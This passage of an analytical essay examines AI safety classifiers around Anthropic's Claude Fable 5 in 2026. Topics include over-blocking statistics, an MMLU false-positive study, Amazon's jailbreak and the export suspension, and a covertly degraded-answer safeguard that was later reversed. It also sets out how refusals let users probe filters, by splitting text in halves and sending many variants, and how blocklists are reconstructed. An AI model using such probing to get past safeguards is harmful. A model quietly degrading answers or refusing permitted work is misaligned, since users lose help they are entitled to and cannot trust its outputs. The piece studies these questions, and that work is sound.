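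A third approach is *trusted access*, in which a company checks who somebody is and then gives them a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic did this by hand for its earlier classifiers, checking whether an organisation was legitimate, followed the company's policies and kept its information secure. It now runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Members can apply to use Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable but with looser safeguards.

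Verification works because it changes *p* in the formula above. A question about how a virus enters a cell is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a known vaccine laboratory, so the company can answer it without lowering its standards for everyone else. The company also no longer has to trust the job title a user types into the chat, which was one of the weaknesses GAO's investigators exploited.

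Vetting excludes people who can't get verified, such as a biology student or an independent security researcher, who may have no organisation to vouch for them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it was available only to a set of US organisations. Vetting can also fail. For instance, somebody who steals a researcher's account gets a model with the relevant filters already relaxed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists who can apply but not how many applicants the company accepts, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people blocked by Fable could realistically get around the block. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that businesses subscribing to Claude Enterprise can use Mythos without joining the cyber program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

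### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after deciding that an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Very broad classifiers made the release of Fable 5 possible. They flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Flagged requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

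Anthropic admitted that it had set the filters more strictly than was ideal, and gave several results to show that they worked:

- An outside bug bounty, which paid people to find jailbreaks, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.
- One outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks in single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.
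- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

The last result deserved more attention because a skilled team had made progress quickly. The partner tested only single messages, and in Cisco's tests of other models, attackers could get much more over several turns.

Anthropic's early figures showed that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This counts sessions, not requests. If a session contains 20 requests and each is equally likely to trigger the filter, a 5% rate per session works out at about 0.26% per request. The remaining sessions also include fallbacks that the filter got right. Rates vary widely between users, since someone who writes marketing copy might never see a fallback and a biologist might see one on almost every request.

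Complaints began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question worked a day or so later. The newsletter also covers a separate outcry over safeguards that Anthropic had planned to hide from users. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had set off the filter, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, an Italian report on the launch. Some observers guessed that the filter also took users' profiles or past conversations into account, but Anthropic didn't give enough technical detail to confirm or rule this out.

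Professional testers had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a mix of work tasks, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 5%, because test writers choose hard technical problems that ordinary users mostly don't ask about.

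### A test with 120 exam questions

False-positive rates are easier to interpret when they come from a fixed set of harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent study, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Each question went to Fable 5 in a separate session, with instructions to reply with only the letter of the answer. The filter blocked 43 of the questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

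| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about which senses rely on chemicals. The test included virology as a subject the filter was expected to flag. Excluding virology, the filter blocked 32 of 105 questions, or 30%. Whether the virology blocks were mistakes depends on what a filter is for, because the answer to an exam question is a single letter, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

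The study emphasizes that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. That gap could easily be chance, because with 15 questions in each subject, one that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample. But chance can't plausibly explain why the filter blocked all 15 school biology questions and none of the 45 in maths, philosophy and econometrics, so it was reacting far more to a question's subject than to its danger.

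The results for computer security differed from those for biology. The cybersecurity filter let through all 15 exam questions, whereas Vals AI found nearly everything blocked. This is probably because the cybersecurity filter targeted practical tasks, such as working on code, while the biology filter was also triggered by textbook facts.

The researchers ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, where each block appeared as an error about Anthropic's usage policy, with no answer from Opus 4.8. One such error can stop an entire job shared by several agents. The researchers warn that their figures describe one version of the filter at one moment. Anthropic has changed the filter several times since.

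### A jailbreak leads to a stricter filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's filters through prompting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration code.

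Anthropic therefore considered this a minor jailbreak. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*, so that a jailbreak has to get through these before it reaches anything dangerous. It made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method got into the margin, or slightly past it into ambiguous security work, but did not reach the attacks that the filter is meant to prevent.

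The account is plausible, but it comes from the company whose product was under suspension. It also shows that the company chose in advance to accept false positives, which are the requests inside the margin that aren't part of an attack.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's method. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive restrictions before this change.

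If Anthropic's own tests are right, the new filter made debugging more frustrating to block help that people could get from weaker models. In the formula above, *M* was small for this behaviour. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would reflect this, because its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The other three are how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others can find the method. The filter may still have been a worthwhile precaution, since the same method might have led to something worse, and the government was unlikely to restore access until the reported flaw was fixed.

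### Loosening the filters again

In early August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting internal and outside experts. It then produced new training data from the rewritten rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork mostly got through.

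Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic illustrates why these are hard to sort with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on venom would avoid helping a poisoner, but it would also have blocked that drug. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and that one observer still complained after the update that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made.

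Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber filters in Claude Code intervene about 60% less often per session with Fable 5.1, which was released at the start of September. The company also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the change came from new rules about what the model may do. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, but not to write code that exploits them. In June, Anthropic had treated looking for vulnerabilities as ambiguous work that the filter was right to block, and Amazon's success in getting Fable 5 to do it had contributed to the suspension.

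Allowing such work may well be right, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier became, because a company can always reduce its false positives by forbidding fewer things.

The biology figure has a similar problem. In August, Anthropic said an update had reduced biology fallbacks by 85%, a count that includes correct fallbacks. In September, it said the same update had made fallbacks 85% less frequent on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. These would be different measurements, and the company doesn't explain how they relate.

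Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security reports that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The September and November reductions for cybersecurity would combine to 84%, but the September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figure also covers Anthropic's chat app and its office tool, Cowork.

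| Change in 2026 | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| June, launch | Fallbacks of any kind in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
| July, new cyber filter | More blocks in routine coding, no figure | Amazon's method blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August, narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content |
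| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session | No critical-severity jailbreak found |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Safeguards as robust as before |

*All figures and claims are Anthropic's own.*

Neither the August nor the September announcement gives a matching figure for false negatives, the harmful requests that the filters miss. A bug bounty shows whether determined people found a serious flaw, not how often ordinary harmful requests get through. Anthropic hired two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cyber filters, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests, which makes a large hidden loss of protection less likely. But without the false negative rate before and after each update, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better classifiers and how much from looser ones.

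In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic published both detection and false-alarm rates for a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after replying. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The stronger classifier makes mistakes too, so these aren't true rates of harm caught.

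A 1% error rate is tolerable here because a flag leads to further review and the user still gets the answer. If the same system blocked conversations instead of flagging them, it would stop about 100,000 harmless ones in every 10 million.

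## Should a refusal say what triggered it?

A refusal should usually name the policy behind it, because this helps honest users more than attackers. Naming the exact words that triggered the refusal is riskier. Hiding the safeguard altogether is worse for users, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it hid one in Claude Fable 5 and had to reverse the decision within two days.

Suppose the garden shop's chatbot refuses to answer the question about houseplants and cats. If the refusal mentions poisons, the customer can ask which plants are safe for cats instead, or complain to the shop. But someone who wants a poison also learns which subject to disguise, and can learn a little more about what the filter blocks from each reworded attempt.

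Even a refusal with no explanation reveals something about what triggered it. If a 1,000-word document contains one blocked word, a user can send half of the document, see whether the filter stops it, and then keep splitting whichever half contains the word. Ten tests are enough to find it, because 2^10 is 1,024. This works less well on a classifier that judges the whole text, because each half may look harmless alone. The provider also can't easily tell an attacker doing this from an editor who wants to know what is wrong with the document.

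### What four designs give away

| Design | What an honest user learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | Something failed, perhaps the server | The same text fails every time |
| Generic refusal | A safeguard stopped the request | Whether each attempt got through |
| Refusal with a category | Which policy to check, and what to appeal | Which safeguard to work on |
| Hidden reduction in quality | Nothing, and may trust a poor answer | Little, without comparing many answers |

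A silent error protects very little, because an attacker can change a few words and try again. It mainly confuses honest users, who may keep sending the same text because they think the service is down.

Claude's API used to return a generic refusal. An older version of Anthropic's documentation told developers that the response would contain no message about the refusal, so they had to write their own. Adding a category to the refusal helps an honest user more than an attacker, who usually knows what is wrong with the request. Someone asking for malware learns little from the word "cyber", but a student whose question about giraffes set off a biology filter learns that the question was probably fine. The category is more useful to an attacker who is disguising a request, because it can show whether the disguise failed or merely set off a different filter.

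Some designs fall between visible and hidden. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to a different model, GPT-5 Instant. Dataconomy's *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (2025) quotes the company's assurance that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but a user who didn't ask could miss the change.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

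When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its biology and cybersecurity filters openly switched users to Opus 4.8. Another safeguard covered work that could help build competing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or writing the software that trains a model across many computers. If Fable 5 detected such a request, it still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse without telling the user.

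Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities. The company later rewrote the paragraph, but Willison (2026) had quoted the original. It gave three examples of how the safeguard could weaken an answer:

- altering the user's prompt
- adding *steering vectors*, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction, much as researchers do with the refusal direction
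- *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the original safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but the system card had specifically ruled that out. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first version changed the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" in the model. The company says the version it launched did not increase those signs of distress.

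Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share. Even so, an average across all traffic is a poor measure of how badly the safeguard would affect the few people it targeted.

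Researchers and developers began to object within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the concealment "shockingly hostile" and argued that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

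### The case for hiding it, and the case against

Anthropic argued that users can probe a visible safeguard and learn to work around it, so it has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, than a hidden safeguard does. Anthropic also said that hiding the safeguard let the company release the model sooner with very few false positives.

The first part of this argument is sound, because a tester can tell from one visible refusal that a safeguard has acted, whereas a weaker answer might be bad luck. Suppose a model normally solves a task 80% of the time and a hidden safeguard cuts this to 60%. A tester would need about 80 attempts with the safeguard active and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

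But the same difficulty affects honest users, who have less reason to run 160 tests. Unlike most graduate students, a rival AI company has the staff and money to compare answers systematically. It would still have to find a way around the safeguard, so concealment might slow it down. But a student could spend weeks on a method that failed only because Fable 5 had deliberately given poor advice.

Hiding the safeguard also undermined trust in answers it hadn't affected, because once people in the field knew about it, any poor answer about training a model could look deliberate. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity.

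Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect told WIRED that secretly weakening the model could also hinder outside firms that test it for safety and reliability. For example, a firm measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research would give it the tasks that triggered the safeguard, and might report that the model was less capable than it was.

Testers can account for a fallback if it is visible. In Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but it switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials. Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards that cause the switch, scored 88%. Readers can see that the safeguards affected Fable 5's score. If they had been hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could have separated their effect from the model's ability.

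Anthropic apologised on 10 June for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said requests flagged for frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic also warned that the visible safeguard needed to cover more requests and might block more harmless ones.

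That is a drawback, but users can see it, work around it and complain about it. Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

### What Claude's API now explains

A refusal by one of Claude's classifiers now comes with two fields, a category and a short explanation. Anthropic lists five categories:

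| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if Claude refuses before writing anything |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or other help with cyberattacks | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous biological methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Making the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

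The explanation is a human-readable sentence. In Anthropic's example, it states only that the request could enable cyber harm, which adds almost nothing to the category. A programmer whose debugging request set off the filter still has to work out which part of the code triggered the refusal. Both fields can also be empty if the refusal doesn't fit a named category.

The categories are most useful when the cause is something the user never typed. For instance, an app's system prompt might ask Claude to write out its reasoning before every answer. Claude could then refuse a harmless question about compost, and the customer wouldn't know why. The category `reasoning_extraction` points the developer to the app's instructions. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead, and checking the app's tool descriptions for similar wording. Switching models is not the recommended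 fix. A developer who still gets refusals after rewording can send the request's ID to Anthropic support.

For other mistakes, Anthropic offers an appeal form for API requests, a feedback command in Claude Code, and a thumbs-down button in its apps. It says it uses these reports to tune its classifiers. Users can only report mistakes they notice, so Anthropic would get few useful reports about a hidden safeguard.

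### When a block reveals what it protects

People can learn what is on a blocklist even if the company doesn't publish it. In 2024, users reconstructed ChatGPT's list by typing in names and seeing which ones ended the chat. Names that worked normally also counted against some theories about how OpenAI had chosen the blocked ones.

The list drew attention to several people who had complained about OpenAI or written about their rights against it. Anyone who looked up Brian Hood to find out why ChatGPT wouldn't name him would quickly find the false bribery story he had wanted to stop. The unexplained blocks also led people to guess at the reasons, as with David Mayer. A message mentioning privacy would have ruled out some theories without revealing who had complained, but naming the legal threat would have drawn more attention to it.

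A refusal can disclose a fact about a person even when the person's name is public. Suppose users ask a chatbot whether various residents of Osterby gave evidence, including Petra Vale, the invented mayor who was a secret witness. If the chatbot answers "no" for everyone else and refuses only for her, the refusal reveals that she was a witness. To keep the secret, it has to refuse the question about every resident, even where the answer is harmless. Users lose some useful answers this way, but far fewer than if the chatbot blocked her name everywhere.

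When the software runs on the user's own device, people may not need to test it. In 2024, AppleInsider found that the instructions Apple had written for its message-summary tool were readable in early test versions of macOS. Those instructions were prompts rather than a blocklist, and the evidence about actual filters is weaker. In July 2025, a forum user called trebligdivad linked to a collection of files presented as Apple's decrypted safety filters. By that user's account, one file mostly avoided the subject of death and also corrected the capitalisation of Apple's brand names. Another user noticed that it didn't seem to include "unalive", which people write to get around filters for "kill". A forum discussion can't establish how Apple used the files or whether the collection was complete.

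A developer can make such a list harder to read by storing a coded fingerprint of each name instead of the name itself. But if the filter on the device can check a name against the list, the device's owner can too, and could test every name in a phone book.

### Limiting how often people can test

Providers can also make repeated testing harder. If each variation of a prompt independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past a filter, closing the account after 20 attempts instead of 300 cuts the chance of success from about 78% to under 10%. An attacker with 15 accounts can still make all 300 attempts, so the provider also has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

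Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time. Anthropic counts refused requests towards the cap, so a company whose harmless work often sets off the filters can use up its allowance on refusals.

Charging for refusals also discourages testing. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in the three categories where it measures low volumes of false positives. A low volume doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate, because relatively few customers ask about biology, and those who do may pay for the filter's mistakes. The charge also depends on prompt length, so an attacker who changes a few words in a short prompt would pay little. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused prompts of 400 tokens each would cost $40, while 10,000 prompts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $10,000.

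Account review is more flexible but less private. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, and has identified a criminal network and a Russian influence operation among its users. A reviewer can recognise that a suspicious series of questions came from a novelist, but has to read the novelist's messages to do so.

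Monitoring across requests requires the provider, or someone else, to store them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it store prompts and replies for 30 days, including customers whose contracts had barred it from storing anything. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of *best-of-N* jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. Each may look insignificant until a classifier analyzes them together. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers can examine ones that its systems flag. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

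Many businesses, particularly banks and others in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed the rule less than three months after introducing it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the planned replacement, in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for misuse, and the customer's staff review what they flag. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without the 30-day storage. The design suits a bank looking for a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It would be much less effective if the customer's managers were responsible for the misuse, since they would receive the warnings.

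OpenAI previewed a similar system in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the customer, but its staff can't read the underlying text to see whether the system made a mistake. A customer who wants to appeal can share the text.

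Both systems are for business customers. The dispute over retention changed nothing for people on Anthropic's consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.
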